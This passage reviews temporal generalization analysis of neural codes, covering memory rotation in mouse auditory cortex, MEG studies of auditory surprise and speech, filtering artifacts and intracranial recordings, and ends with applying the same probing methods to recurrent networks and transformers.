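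The 2019 preprint of the study reports on 522 neurons from seven mice. Libby and Buschman trained one classifier to distinguish A from X during the first chord, and another to distinguish C from Z during the third. The weights of the two classifiers were 94 degrees apart on the first day and 77 degrees apart on the fourth. The response to A had become more like the response to C, and the response to X more like the response to Z.

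This similarity helps with prediction. By the fourth day, the neurons' response to A already contained some of the pattern for C. But the association also worked backwards: if a mouse heard A, B and then unexpectedly Z, the activity moved towards the pattern for X, and the classifier trained on the first chord tended to give the wrong answer. So a decoder can fall below chance simply because the response to a new stimulus resembles the response to the wrong earlier one. This effect would largely cancel out in a grid averaged over equal numbers of expected and unexpected sequences.

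The first chord could still be decoded, however. Libby and Buschman trained a third classifier during the third chord to distinguish sequences that began with A from those that began with X. It worked on both expected and unexpected sequences, but did not distinguish A from X while those chords were playing. On the fourth day, its weights were 94 degrees from those of the C/Z classifier. Libby and Buschman concluded that the memory had rotated into a direction that the new chord didn't disturb.

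The angle is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Libby and Buschman trained the memory classifier on equal numbers of trials with C and Z, so the difference between C and Z acted as noise, and training favours weights that ignore noise. If the pattern differences for the memory and the new chord were actually 60 degrees apart, with lengths of 2 and 4 standard deviations of the noise respectively, linear discriminant analysis would give weights about 97 degrees apart. The support vector machine they used should behave similarly.

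The better evidence is that the memory classifier worked on unexpected sequences. A readout can ignore the new chord as long as the two pattern differences don't lie on the same line. If θ is the angle between them and the noise is equal and independent across neurons, this readout keeps a fraction sin θ of the separation between memory patterns, which is 87% at 60 degrees and 100% at 90. A right angle therefore protects a memory best, but other angles can also work.

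It is also not certain what the mice's neurons were storing. A always came before B, and X before Y, so the memory classifier could have used a lingering response to the second chord, which ended only 75 milliseconds before the third began. Libby and Buschman found that more neurons kept or switched their preference than would be expected if preferences for the first and second chords were independent. That makes a chance combination of preferences unlikely, but varying A and B separately would be a clearer test.

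### One stable neuron and one switching neuron

Libby and Buschman found that most neurons with a clear preference were one of two types. "Stable" neurons kept their preference for A or X throughout the sequence, while "switching" neurons reversed it. Both types contributed to perception and to memory, so the rotation did not come from one group of neurons responding to the chord and another holding it in memory.

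One neuron of each type is enough for a 90-degree rotation. Suppose they fire at these rates, in spikes per second:

| Neuron | While the chord is playing: A / X | In memory: A / X |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 10 / 2 | 10 / 2 |
| Switching | 10 / 2 | 2 / 10 |

The difference between the two chords' patterns is (8, 8) during perception and (8, −8) in memory. The dot product of these differences is 8 × 8 − 8 × 8 = 0, so they are at right angles. A decoder trained during perception adds the two neurons' rates, but in memory the sum is 12 for both chords, so it performs at chance. A memory decoder that subtracts the switching neuron's rate from the stable neuron's gets 8 for A and −8 for X.

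Suppose the mouse remembers X, and a new sound resembling A adds 8 spikes per second to both neurons. If the memory had kept the same pattern as perception, the rates would go from (2, 2) to (10, 10), which is the pattern for A. With the rotated memory, they go from (2, 10) to (10, 18). The difference between the two rates stays at −8, so it still indicates X.

With switching neurons alone, the difference in firing rate between A and X reverses fully, from 8 to −8 spikes per second, which does not protect the memory from new sounds. A rate of 10 could mean that A is playing or that the mouse remembers X. If the mouse remembers A, the rate is 2, and a new sound that adds 8 spikes per second raises it to 10, which turns the memory into X.

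For a mixture of s stable and w switching neurons with equally strong preferences, the angle of rotation follows from

cos θ = (s − w) / (s + w)

Equal numbers of stable and switching neurons give an angle of 90 degrees. If most neurons switch, the angle is larger and a transferred decoder performs below chance. For example, 40 stable and 60 switching neurons give an angle of about 102 degrees. The partial reversal in the monkeys and the rotation in the mice could therefore come from the same mechanism with different proportions of the two types, though nobody has shown that they do.

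The proportions of stable and switching neurons in the mice would not by themselves produce a 90-degree rotation. In the preprint, 40% of the neurons were stable, 13% were switching and the rest had no significant preference. If the stable and switching neurons had equally strong preferences, the rotation would be only 59 degrees. Using the average classifier weights Libby and Buschman report, which were smaller for switching neurons, lowers it to about 46 degrees. If the full rotation was close to 90 degrees, as they report, differences between neurons within each type must account for the rest. Some of those differences are probably estimation error, which also pushes angles towards 90 degrees.

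Quanta Magazine's *The Brain ‘Rotates’ Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021) reports that in Libby and Buschman's models, mixing stable and switching neurons took fewer neurons and less energy than other ways of making the sensory and memory patterns orthogonal. Buschman told the magazine that both sides in the debate over persistent and dynamic codes were right, because stable neurons provide persistence and switching neurons provide change. *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in artificial and biological neural networks* likewise found that artificial recurrent networks combined static and dynamic codes to overcome this interference.

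### Possible causes of below-chance transfer

A code may reverse to protect memories, but three simpler causes can also make a transferred decoder perform below chance, and each affects the generalization matrix differently.

| Cause | Expected matrix | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound or adaptation | A dip between the stimulus period and the time just after it, which then fades | Vary the stimulus duration and see whether the dip moves with the stimulus's end |
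| Oscillation | Patches above and below chance that alternate at regular intervals | Vary the duration and see whether the dips stay at the same times after onset |
| Signal in the baseline | A dip wherever the signal is weaker than it was in the baseline | Repeat the analysis without subtracting the baseline |
| Protective recoding | A lasting memory block that transfers to perception at or below chance | Present new input and compare remembered with ignored stimuli |

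**Rebound** does not require memory. Suppose a neuron has a resting rate of 5 spikes per second, and fires at 10 for an image on the left and 2 for one on the right. When the image disappears, the rate overshoots its resting level by half of the earlier deviation, so it falls to 2.5 after a left image and rises to 6.5 after a right one. The left-minus-right difference changes from 8 to −4. Rebound is a natural explanation for the dip that Carlson and colleagues found in 2011, since the dip came when the image disappeared.

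Rebound explains the monkey recordings less well. Both halves of the ventrolateral population encoded the cue's location about equally well while it was on, but only the slow half reversed. The reversed pattern also lasted through the one-second delay, although a slow enough rebound could last that long. Because the cue always stayed on for half a second, Cavanagh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reversal depended on the time since the cue appeared or since it disappeared.

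An **oscillation** with the same phase on every trial reverses the pattern after half a cycle and restores it after a full one. With a 10-hertz rhythm, a decoder's accuracy dips below chance 50 milliseconds after its training time and recovers after 100. If one source oscillates, accuracy on the diagonal falls to chance twice per cycle, as the signal passes through zero. If two sources oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, accuracy can stay level along the diagonal, with stripes parallel to it. A memory pattern that keeps the same sign for a whole second rules out any single rhythm faster than half a cycle per second, so oscillation is an unlikely explanation for the monkeys' reversal. A single dip at the end of an image would be harder to interpret if the image were shown for only one duration.

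**Baseline subtraction** can create a reversal that never happened in the brain. Researchers often subtract each trial's average activity just before a stimulus from the rest of the trial, to remove slow drifts. Suppose the difference between two classes is 4 in the baseline, 10 during the stimulus and 0 later. After subtraction, the values are 0, 6 and −4. A decoder trained during the stimulus now scores below chance at the later time, and a decoder trained at the later time appears to find information that had gone. (A filter that removes slow fluctuations can do something similar, because it in effect subtracts a running average.)

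This can happen when the baseline before one stimulus contains the memory of an earlier one, or when volunteers can predict what is coming. It can't explain the reversal in the monkeys, because the cued location was random and the baseline before the first cue held no information about it. For their main decoder, Cavanagh and colleagues also normalized each neuron's activity by its average over many trials. This shifts the patterns for all locations equally, so pattern differences that pointed in opposite directions before normalization still do afterward.

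**Protective recoding** has mixed support. In the mice, information about the first chord survived an unexpected third chord, as the theory predicts. The preprint also reports a stronger response to an unexpected third chord when the memory signal just before it was stronger (p = 0.01), which suggests that the memory affected how the cortex processed new sounds. But the mice had no reason to remember anything and made no responses, so the experiment can't show whether the rotation helps an animal remember.

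The monkeys had to remember the location, and decoding of it was better on correct trials than on errors. Cavanagh and colleagues suggest that the reversal may separate remembered items from those in view, or may be part of how the brain loads information into memory. Two of their results count against the idea that it protects memories from new stimuli. When the reward came first, its code also reversed, although the monkeys didn't need to remember the reward to respond correctly. When the reward cue came second, the reversed code for the location largely collapsed, so the reversal had not protected it from the one new stimulus in the task.

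A more direct test would present the same stimuli for different durations and have human volunteers or trained animals remember some and ignore others. A rebound should follow the end of both remembered and ignored stimuli, while a recoding that serves memory should be stronger for the remembered ones. Researchers could then present new input during the delay and test whether errors are less common on trials with a larger rotation.

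Such reversals also occur in people during more natural tasks. *Neural codes track prior events in a narrative and predict subsequent memory* found that while people followed a story containing a series of rituals, the pattern for the preceding ritual was anticorrelated with the pattern for the current one. This happened in visual areas at the back of the brain and in parts of the frontal lobe. Two earlier fMRI studies had found rotated codes for remembered objects and striped patterns. In fMRI, blood oxygen often dips below its resting level for several seconds after a strong response, which could reverse a pattern even if the neurons' preferences stayed the same.

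## Unexpected sounds and running speech in human recordings

MEG, unlike fMRI, can show whether a pattern of brain activity changes within a tenth of a second. In *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) used MEG to compare two kinds of surprise in the same nine listeners. On each trial, a listener heard five short sounds that were either all identical (xxxxx) or identical except for the last (xxxxY). *How Does the Extraction of Local and Global Auditory Regularities Vary*, a study with the same design, used 50-millisecond tones that started 150 milliseconds apart, so each sequence lasted about two-thirds of a second.

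King and colleagues made each sequence common in some blocks and rare in others:

| Block | 80% of trials | 20% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly identical sounds | xxxxx | xxxxY |
| Mostly a different last sound | xxxxY | xxxxx |

A final Y is a local surprise because it breaks the run of four identical sounds. A rare sequence is a global surprise, so when most trials end in Y, xxxxx is a global surprise even though its five sounds are identical.

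The researchers expected the two surprises to produce different matrices. A local surprise evokes an early response that peaks between about 100 and 150 milliseconds. On one theory, this response is an error signal that travels through a series of brain areas until the brain has explained the sound. That should produce a band along the diagonal. A global surprise evokes a later response, the P300, which depends on the person noticing the surprise. Researchers often link the P300 to the updating of working memory, which should keep the same areas active and produce a square.

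For each listener, King and colleagues trained decoders on readings from 306 sensors across 780 trials. The decoders first separated xxxxx from xxxxY (390 trials each), and then frequent sequences from rare ones (600 and 180 trials). Times in the table are measured from the start of the fifth sound.

| Surprise | Decodable | AUC on the diagonal | Transfer to other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 82 to 508 ms | 0.70 at 120 ms | About 100 ms per decoder |
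| Global | About 125 ms to the end of the trial at 700 ms | 0.66 at 350 ms | Nearly the whole period |

The temporal generalization matrix for the local effect was a band along the diagonal, while the matrix for the global effect was nearly a square. A local decoder was as accurate as the diagonal, where training and test times match, for only about 50 milliseconds. Global decoders trained before 350 milliseconds generalized slightly less well than those trained later, so the neural pattern was probably still stabilizing before then.

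In the local band, a decoder trained at 114 milliseconds had an AUC of 0.71 at that time but 0.34, which is below chance, at 200 milliseconds. Decoding on the diagonal stayed above chance between those times. It wouldn't have if a single pattern had changed sign, so at least one other pattern was involved. King and colleagues suggest that inhibition followed excitation in the same area or that currents in the cortex reversed direction, which MEG can't distinguish. They argue that only the part of the band after 150 milliseconds clearly fits a chain.

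### Two matrices from the same trials

Neither noise nor blurring explains both results, although each could explain one matrix on its own. Decoders too noisy to transfer could produce the diagonal matrix, and smoothing, or the mixing of sources at the sensors, could blur a chain into the square one. But the two matrices come from the same trials, participants, sensors and filters, and only the labels differ. Blurring that turned a chain into a square half a second wide should have done the same to the response to local surprises. Noisy weights should have hurt the global decoders more, since they had only 180 rare trials to learn from. The local signal was not too weak to transfer either, because its peak AUC was slightly higher than the global one.

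The comparison can't rule out a problem that affects only one set of labels. If the time listeners took to notice a rare sequence varied, that would blur only the global matrix. The local labels also correspond to a physical difference in the last sound, so part of the band may reflect the ordinary response to a change of tone.

Both decoders detected whether a sound or sequence was surprising, not which sounds the listener had heard. The square generalization pattern is therefore evidence that a brain state lasted, but not that this state stored the sequence. King and colleagues left open whether the pattern reflects the content of working memory or a briefer updating process.

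### Three speech sounds at once

In running speech, each sound ends long before the brain's response to it does. In *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* (2022), Gwilliams, King and colleagues recorded MEG from 21 native English speakers listening to two hours of stories read by synthetic voices. Each person heard 50,518 speech sounds. The researchers decoded 14 features of these sounds, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate (as in "b" but not "p").

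Loudness and pitch differ between sounds, so the researchers first subtracted the part of the recordings that could be predicted from them. They then trained a decoder for each feature on half of the data and used the other half to check whether the decoder's output followed that feature or only correlated ones.

A speech sound lasted 78 milliseconds on average, but its features stayed decodable for about 300. Neural activity at any moment therefore held information about three or four sounds, and decoders could recover the features of the current sound and the three before it. Each decoder, however, worked for only about 80 milliseconds.

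A simplified timeline shows how this could keep sounds distinct. Suppose the three sounds of "cat" start 80 milliseconds apart, and the response to each passes through pattern A (60 to 140 milliseconds after the sound starts), pattern B (140 to 220) and pattern C (220 to 300).

| Time since the word began | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–140 ms | k | | |
| 140–220 ms | a | k | |
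| 220–300 ms | t | a | k |
| 300–380 ms | next sound | t | a |
| 380–460 ms | later sound | next sound | t |

Between 220 and 300 milliseconds, all three sounds are present, each in a different pattern. Suppose a pattern has the value +1 if the vocal cords vibrate for its sound and −1 if they don't. They vibrate for "a" but not for "k" or "t", so the values in A, B and C are (−1, +1, −1). For "act", which has the same sounds in another order, they are (−1, −1, +1). If all three sounds shared one pattern that lasted 240 milliseconds, their values would add up to −1 for both words, so the activity at that moment wouldn't distinguish them.

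This also weakens the objection that a dynamic code would be hard for a downstream area to read. The area would have to change its weights to follow one sound, but it could read the sequence with fixed weights, because a readout of A always gives the newest sound, B the one before it, and C the oldest. The rotation of memories in the mouse auditory cortex also separates old input from new, but it needs only two patterns.

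For such a scheme to work, the same sound must produce the same series of patterns wherever it occurs in a word. Gwilliams and colleagues trained decoders on the first sounds of words and found that they partly transferred to the second, third, last and second-to-last sounds. At their best, the decoders explained 71% of the explainable variance for first sounds and between 23% and 37% for the others. The difference may arise because the brain also encodes position, or because first sounds resemble one another in other ways, such as how predictable they are.

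The researchers also decoded how long ago a sound had started, between 100 and 400 milliseconds. The decoded and true times correlated at 0.87 (0.83 in the methods section). This correlation must come from averages over many sounds, because a single reading has several correct answers. A reading taken 120 milliseconds after one sound is also about 200 milliseconds after the previous one and 280 after the one before that, but a decoder can give only one answer. Over single readings, the correlation could not exceed about 0.2 if sounds came exactly every 78 milliseconds, or about 0.5 if their timing were completely irregular. The correlation shows that the average response changes systematically with time, but the short period over which each feature decoder works is better evidence that the code separates older sounds from newer ones.

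Gwilliams and colleagues measured the overlap between neighbouring sounds by counting the matrix cells in which both were decodable. The overlap was 7.3% in the brain recordings and 92.5% in a spectrogram of the stories, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. The decodable cells for the spectrogram also formed a square, so the movement of the neural code isn't simply a property of the sound.

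The 7.3% is probably too low, though, because a cell counted only if its AUC was above about 0.507. Decoding accuracy was typically 51 to 52%, and it reached significance only because each person heard so many sounds. In the bell-curve model, an accuracy of 51% corresponds to an AUC of 0.514. A 60-degree rotation halves the distance from chance, which lowers the AUC to 0.507. Two patterns 60 degrees apart could therefore overlap considerably and still count as separate.

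### Sounds, words and phrases

The pattern may also change faster when speech is faster. Decoders transferred for 56 milliseconds longer on the longest quarter of sounds, which lasted 135 milliseconds on average, than on the shortest quarter, which lasted 45. The band in the matrix was tilted at 47.1 degrees for long sounds and 42.3 for short ones. Gwilliams and colleagues infer that the brain adjusts its speed to keep roughly the same number of sounds active. But the tilts correspond to only about an 18% difference in speed, while the durations differ threefold. Long sounds are probably also more often vowels, so the two groups may differ in more than length.

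Predictable sounds became decodable slightly earlier than surprising ones. When the sounds heard so far still fit many different words, their features stayed decodable for longer, which would help a listener who has to revise a guess about the word.

Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, extended the analysis from speech sounds to whole sentences, using partly the same recordings. They decoded 54 features at six levels and aligned the data to the end of each word. For five levels, they report both how long the information was decodable and how long a single pattern carried it:

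| Level | Example of a feature | Information decodable | One pattern works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sound | Whether the vocal cords vibrate | 184 ms | 64 ms |
| Word form | How common the word is | 752 ms | 384 ms |
| Word class | Noun or verb | 536 ms | 224 ms |
| Syntactic operation | Phrases that open or close at the word | 1,392 ms | 720 ms |
| Syntactic state | Depth of the word within the sentence structure | 1,250 ms | 1,600 ms |

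At the first four levels, the information lasted two to three times as long as any one pattern. The researchers call this hierarchical dynamic coding, in which each level has a moving code and the codes for larger units move more slowly. They compare the moving patterns to the signals that encode each token's position in a transformer's text.

The last row can't be taken at face value, because a pattern can't carry information for longer than the information is there. Gwilliams and colleagues advise caution about this level. A word's depth in the sentence is usually close to that of its neighbours, so a decoder can seem to find one word's depth long after the brain has stopped representing it. In a simulation, even a brief response to this feature looked long-lasting. Their main result, a correlation of strength 0.89 between level and pattern lifetime (p = 0.034), includes this row. Without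 it, the lifetimes in the table give a correlation of 0.83 over four levels (p about 0.17). Speech sounds clearly have the fastest code, but the evidence that the code slows steadily from level to level is weak, and word class doesn't fit the order.

The researchers argue that these speeds prevent neighbouring units from interfering with each other. To test the idea, they simulated a feature that alternated between +1 and −1 from word to word, and a brain response lasting 293 milliseconds, the length of the average word. When the response to every word appeared at the same sensors, the responses cancelled out and the researchers could not recover the feature. They could recover it when two seconds of silence separated the words, or when the response moved across sensors.

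That simulation is a worst case, because real features don't alternate so neatly. The measured lifetimes also fit the argument better at some levels than at others. A pattern for a speech sound lasts 64 milliseconds, which is shorter than the average speech sound, and a pattern for word class lasts 224 milliseconds, which is shorter than the average word. But a pattern for word form lasts 384 milliseconds, so it would still encode one word when it began to encode the next.

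The larger units also became decodable earlier. Features of phrases could be decoded from about 190 milliseconds before the end of a word, and features of its last sound from only 40 milliseconds before. Gwilliams and colleagues suggest that listeners predict the structure of a sentence before they have heard all of it. These results don't show that listeners use the moving code to understand speech. The participants answered simple questions about the stories with 98% accuracy, which left too few errors to test whether people mishear words when the patterns overlap more.

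### Mixed sources and smoothed signals

Neighbouring MEG sensors pick up much the same mixture of sources. Suppose one group of neurons produces readings of (1, 0.8) at two sensors, and a different group later produces (0.8, 1). The active neurons are completely different, but the sensor pattern rotates by only 13 degrees, so a decoder trained on the first pattern may work almost perfectly on the second. *Testing the generalization of neural representations* warns that such mixing makes different representations look spuriously similar. As noted earlier, linear discriminant analysis can undo mixing if it is invertible, but here it is not, because the brain has far more sources than a helmet has sensors.

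Mixing therefore mostly casts doubt on the interpretation of squares, such as the one for global surprises. A diagonal band is harder to explain by mixing, though it doesn't show that activity moved from one brain area to another. In the 2022 speech recordings, for example, the patterns for phonetic features changed but stayed over auditory regions. Recording inside the skull addresses mixing better than trying to reconstruct the sources from the sensor readings, which requires strong assumptions.

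Smoothing also favours stability. If a signal passes through a chain of very brief, unrelated patterns, and a researcher averages it over a window of length W, two moments separated by Δ share part of their data. For Δ smaller than W, the cosine of the angle between their patterns is

cos θ = 1 − Δ/W

Smoothing with a 50-millisecond window would make patterns from moments 25 milliseconds apart differ by 60 degrees instead of 90. King and colleagues removed frequencies above 40 hertz, which blurs the signal over roughly 25 milliseconds, and the 2022 speech study removed those above 50 hertz. This smoothing alone could not produce patterns that last 64 to 100 milliseconds. A good general check is to pass a simulated brief response through the same filters and compare the width of its band with that of the real response.

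Leaving the data unsmoothed can also mislead researchers. Higgins, van Es and colleagues show in *The relationship between frequency content and representational dynamics* that each rhythm in the brain's response appears at twice its frequency in the curve of decoding accuracy. If the difference between two classes swings between positive and negative five times a second, it is large ten times a second, and the accuracy of a decoder trained at each moment peaks each time. A researcher could mistake these peaks for separate processing stages. They recommend stronger low-pass filtering, but this also widens the diagonal, so researchers have to weigh the two problems against each other.

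### Decodable signals that a filter creates

High-pass filters are a more serious problem, because they can create a decodable signal where the brain had none. These filters remove slow drifts by, in effect, subtracting a running average. Suppose the responses to two pictures differ by 10 units, but only during the half second that a picture is on the screen, and a filter subtracts the average over a five-second window centred on each moment. For about two seconds before and after the picture, the window contains the whole response, so the filter subtracts 10 × 0.5 / 5 = 1 unit from a true difference of zero.

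| Time since the picture appeared | True difference | After the filter | After baseline subtraction as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 s | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 s | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| After 3 s | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With enough trials, a decoder trained on the filtered data could identify the picture during the silent delay and before the picture appeared. A decoder trained on the real response would score below chance at those times. Subtracting the baseline creates another error, even though it seems to correct the first. It adds 1 unit at every time point, including after three seconds, when the filter no longer subtracts anything. The original pattern then seems to return late in the delay, as if the brain had reactivated the memory.

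In *High-pass filtering artifacts in multivariate classification of neural time series data* (2021), van Driel, Olivers and Fahrenfort found displaced patterns of this kind in real and simulated EEG from a memory task. The false patterns were particularly clear in generalization matrices, especially with baseline correction, and could arise even when the filter removed only frequencies below 0.05 hertz. Acunzo, Mackenzie and van Rossum had already shown in *Systematic biases in early ERP and ERF components* (2012) that high-pass filters can bias the early parts of averaged responses.

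As a remedy, van Driel and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the slow drift in each recording and subtract the curve. They leave the periods containing trial events out of the fit, so the brain's response can't be fitted as drift. They advise that clean data with a strong signal may not need a filter.

*Testing the generalization of neural representations* suggests that high-pass filters may be largely responsible for the many reports of below-chance transfer. But filters don't explain well the dip that King and colleagues found at 200 milliseconds. The reversal in their MEG data was nearly as strong as the original effect. In the example above, the false signal has the opposite sign but is only a tenth the size of the real one, and for a 50-millisecond response it would be just 1% of the size. King and colleagues also don't describe using a high-pass filter.

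Both speech studies used a 0.1-hertz high-pass filter and no baseline correction, and the 2022 study reports that its results did not depend on the filter. This is reassuring for speech sounds, which stayed decodable for only 300 milliseconds. The claims about phrases need a separate check because they concern signals that last more than a second. Gwilliams and colleagues argue that filtering can't easily explain why larger units stay decodable for longer. But features of larger units also tend to change more slowly, and a high-pass filter distorts slow signals most.

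### Stages that start at different times

As noted earlier, a chain of stages can look stable if its timing varies between trials. A short calculation shows how much variation this takes. Suppose a response consists of many short stages with unrelated patterns, and the whole chain starts earlier on some trials and later on others. If the starting times follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average patterns at two moments separated by Δ have

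cos θ ≈ exp( −Δ² / 4s² )

If each stage lasts 50 milliseconds and the starting time doesn't vary, the patterns at two moments 100 milliseconds apart are at right angles, with a cosine of 0. The cosine rises to 0.37 if the starting time varies by 50 milliseconds, and to 0.78 if it varies by 100.

The same formula gives a rough test of the square for global surprises. The starting time would have to vary by about 300 milliseconds to make patterns 200 milliseconds apart nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.9. That seems too much for a response that became decodable about 125 milliseconds after the last sound. A chain of a few long stages would need less variation, so a slow sequence remains possible.

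Variable timing can also make a few states look like many. Vidaurre, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Temporally Unconstrained Decoding Reveals Consistent but Time-Varying Stages of Stimulus Processing*, simulated 200 two-second trials in which activity always passed through the same five states. The time spent in each state varied, so the trials drifted further and further apart. The matrix was sharp at the start and blurred later, as if the code had become more stable, and the decoders' weights fell into more than five groups. (Part of the blurring was genuine, because the average length of a state rose from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.)

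They address this by allowing timing to differ between trials. They train a decoder at every time point, group the decoders that work well at one another's time points, and derive three to six decoders from these groups. A statistical model then estimates when each decoder applies on each trial, taking into account which one applied just before.

Vidaurre and colleagues tried this on MEG recordings from ten volunteers who pressed a button when a striped pattern matched a remembered orientation. *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates* had found both a dynamic and a stable component in the same recordings. Vidaurre and colleagues explained both components with a few states that occurred in the same order on fast and slow trials. In one representative session, the states came about a quarter of a second earlier when the volunteer responded quickly.

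The method uses a trial's correct answer to choose the decoder, so it overestimates how well it can decode that trial. Vidaurre and colleagues correct for this by comparing the result with one from data with shuffled labels. Their better evidence is that the timing of the states predicted reaction times, which the model had never used. Some of that link may come from preparing the button press, since the decoded signal was strongest over motor and frontal regions. Aligning trials to the press as well as to the picture would help to separate this preparation from the response to the picture.

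### Recordings from inside the skull

Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (*Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, 2023) avoided most of the mixing by recording from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Ten patients with epilepsy, who had the electrodes for medical reasons, looked at pictures shown for 300 to 1,500 milliseconds. Of 907 usable electrodes, 430 responded to the pictures. The researchers measured the strength of activity between 70 and 150 hertz, which tracks the firing of nearby neurons. This measure has no positive or negative direction, so unlike an MEG signal, it can't flip when currents reverse.

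The response faded while the picture was still on the screen. By 800 to 900 milliseconds it was about 80% below its peak, and single electrodes had lost a similar share of their preference for particular categories. Yet decoders trained on all the electrodes in a region could still distinguish faces from watches. Their average AUC between 100 and 900 milliseconds was 0.998 in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, and 0.92 in the occipital cortex, at the back. Decoders trained on the strong early response also worked on the weak later one, and vice versa, producing a square matrix. A weaker response need not be much harder to decode. If the means of two classes start 10 standard deviations apart, they are still 2 apart after an 80% loss, which gives an AUC of 0.92.

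In the parietal and prefrontal cortex, the category was decodable only from about 150 to 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, however long it stayed. These regions had fewer responsive electrodes, so Vishne and colleagues reduced the number in the visual regions to match the prefrontal cortex. The category remained decodable in the visual regions throughout, so poor coverage is unlikely to explain the brief prefrontal decoding. However, the prefrontal signal was also weaker, and a weak signal is easier to miss as it fades.

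The visual cortex may have kept a stable code, while the response to speech kept changing, because a picture that stays on the screen is not followed by another whose pattern could interfere with its own. *Discrete and continuous mechanisms of temporal selection in rapid visual streams* offers some support. Its decoders, trained on pictures in a separate task, revealed an early phase of brief patterns and a later, sustained phase. When the pictures came in a rapid stream, the early phase was much the same, with a decoder trained at 120 milliseconds working only from 90 to 190 milliseconds, but the sustained phase almost disappeared.

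## Carrying a probe from one word position to another in language models

In a brain recording, ongoing processing and new input share a single time axis. *From Thought to Action* (2025), for example, reports that the brain's code for letters moves through different patterns during language production. Each later pattern occurs both further into the processing of one letter and closer to the next letter.

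A transformer separates these two kinds of progress, processing the same text further at each layer and taking in a new token at each position. One layer at one position therefore corresponds to a moment in a brain recording. A full test would train a probe at each such place and test it at all the others, which would produce about ten million scores for the 3,200 vectors in the earlier example of a 100-token text. A more practical test varies only the position or only the layer.

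Researchers also have to align the texts to a common reference point, such as the subject of the sentence, because position 57 holds different words in different texts. They similarly align brain recordings to the moment a picture appears.

Testing a probe across only layers or only positions can be misleading. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) matched the vector at each layer and position to the nearest token in the model's vocabulary. In layers 0 to 6, this was mostly the token at that position. In layers 21 to 26, it was mostly the next token, which the model was about to predict. In "the cat sat", the vector at "cat" would therefore carry "cat" in the early layers and "sat" in the late ones. A researcher who labelled all of these vectors "cat" would find that a probe trained on the early layers failed in the late ones, and might mistake a change of content for a change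 of code.

Training a new probe at each place fills only the diagonal of the grid. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained small transformers on sequences of numbers in which each number followed from the two before it. Each sequence used one of two rules, which the model had to infer. In two-layer models, probes for the rule were near chance in the first layer and highly accurate in the second, which shows only where the rule becomes linearly readable.

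### The number of a subject in a recurrent network

In an early test of this kind, *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) applied King and Dehaene's temporal generalization matrix to a recurrent network with two layers of 650 units. A recurrent network is an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and carries an internal state forward. Like a brain, it has a single time axis.

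They studied how the network makes a verb agree with its subject. In the invented example "The key near the cabinets almost always sticks", the verb has to agree with "key", although the plural "cabinets" is closer. All the sentences for the matrix had this layout, with the subject at step 0, a noun of the opposite number at step 3 and the verb at step 6.

When Giulianelli and colleagues trained one probe on all the words together, it decoded grammatical number best around the subject and the verb, and less well in between. But the network usually gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, so it must have kept the information in some form. This gave them reason to suspect that the code changed, so they built the full matrix, with probes that predicted whether the main verb was singular or plural.

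In sentences where the network preferred the correct verb, the researchers tested probes on the second layer's memory cell, the part of the state that holds information for longest. Probes trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly to other steps. Probes trained at steps 1 to 5 transferred well among those steps, even across the misleading noun, and the probe from step 4 worked best overall. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the network has a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a lasting "deep" code during the words that follow.

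However, the lasting code may already have been present at the subject. Suppose the subject's number changes the activity there by 6 units along a short-lived direction and by 2 units along a lasting one, with a noise of 1 unit in each. A probe trained at the subject puts three times as much weight on the short-lived direction as on the lasting one, so its AUC is only 0.67 at later words, where only the lasting difference remains. A probe trained at a later word uses only the lasting direction, and its AUC is 0.92 both there and at the subject. Poor transfer from the subject to later words is therefore weak evidence that the network recodes the number afterwards, and transfer from later words back to the subject is a better test.

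The stability between steps 1 and 5 is less surprising in this kind of network than it would be in a brain. At each step, the memory cell multiplies each of its old values by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a new value. If the multiplier stays near 1 and little is added, each unit keeps nearly the same value.

### Sentences that the network got wrong

In sentences where the network preferred the wrong verb, probes did worse from the start, even on the diagonal and before the misleading noun appeared. After that noun, at steps 4 and 5, their accuracy fell below chance.

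Giulianelli and colleagues describe this as a state with no information about the number, but losing that information would only lower accuracy to chance, not below it. The misleading noun always has the opposite number to the subject, so the simplest explanation is that the state now carries the number of "cabinets" instead of "key", in the same code. The selection of sentences makes this likely, since a network about to prefer "stick" should encode "plural" somewhere in its state.

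To test whether the network used the information the probes had found, the researchers paused it just after the subject. They applied probes to both layers, measured how far the predictions were from the correct grammatical number, and shifted the activity slightly in the direction that reduced the error. The network then read the rest of the sentence as usual. Probes at later words also became more accurate, so the shift lasted.

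The test set had 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense variants of each with the same grammar. Accuracy in choosing the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the natural sentences (only three more correct out of 41) and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones (18 more out of 369). The intervention also used the correct answer to decide which way to push the network's activity. The result is reasonable evidence that the network's choice of verb depends on activity along the probes' directions, though the effect was smaller than the percentages make it seem.

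### Why shared weights favour a stable code

Transformers have no state that passes from one position to the next in this way, but another feature of their design favours stable codes. Each layer applies the same weights at every token position. A unit in the feed-forward part of a layer computes

activation = f(w·x + b)

where x is the vector at the current position, f is a fixed function, and w and b are the same at position 10 as at position 1,000.

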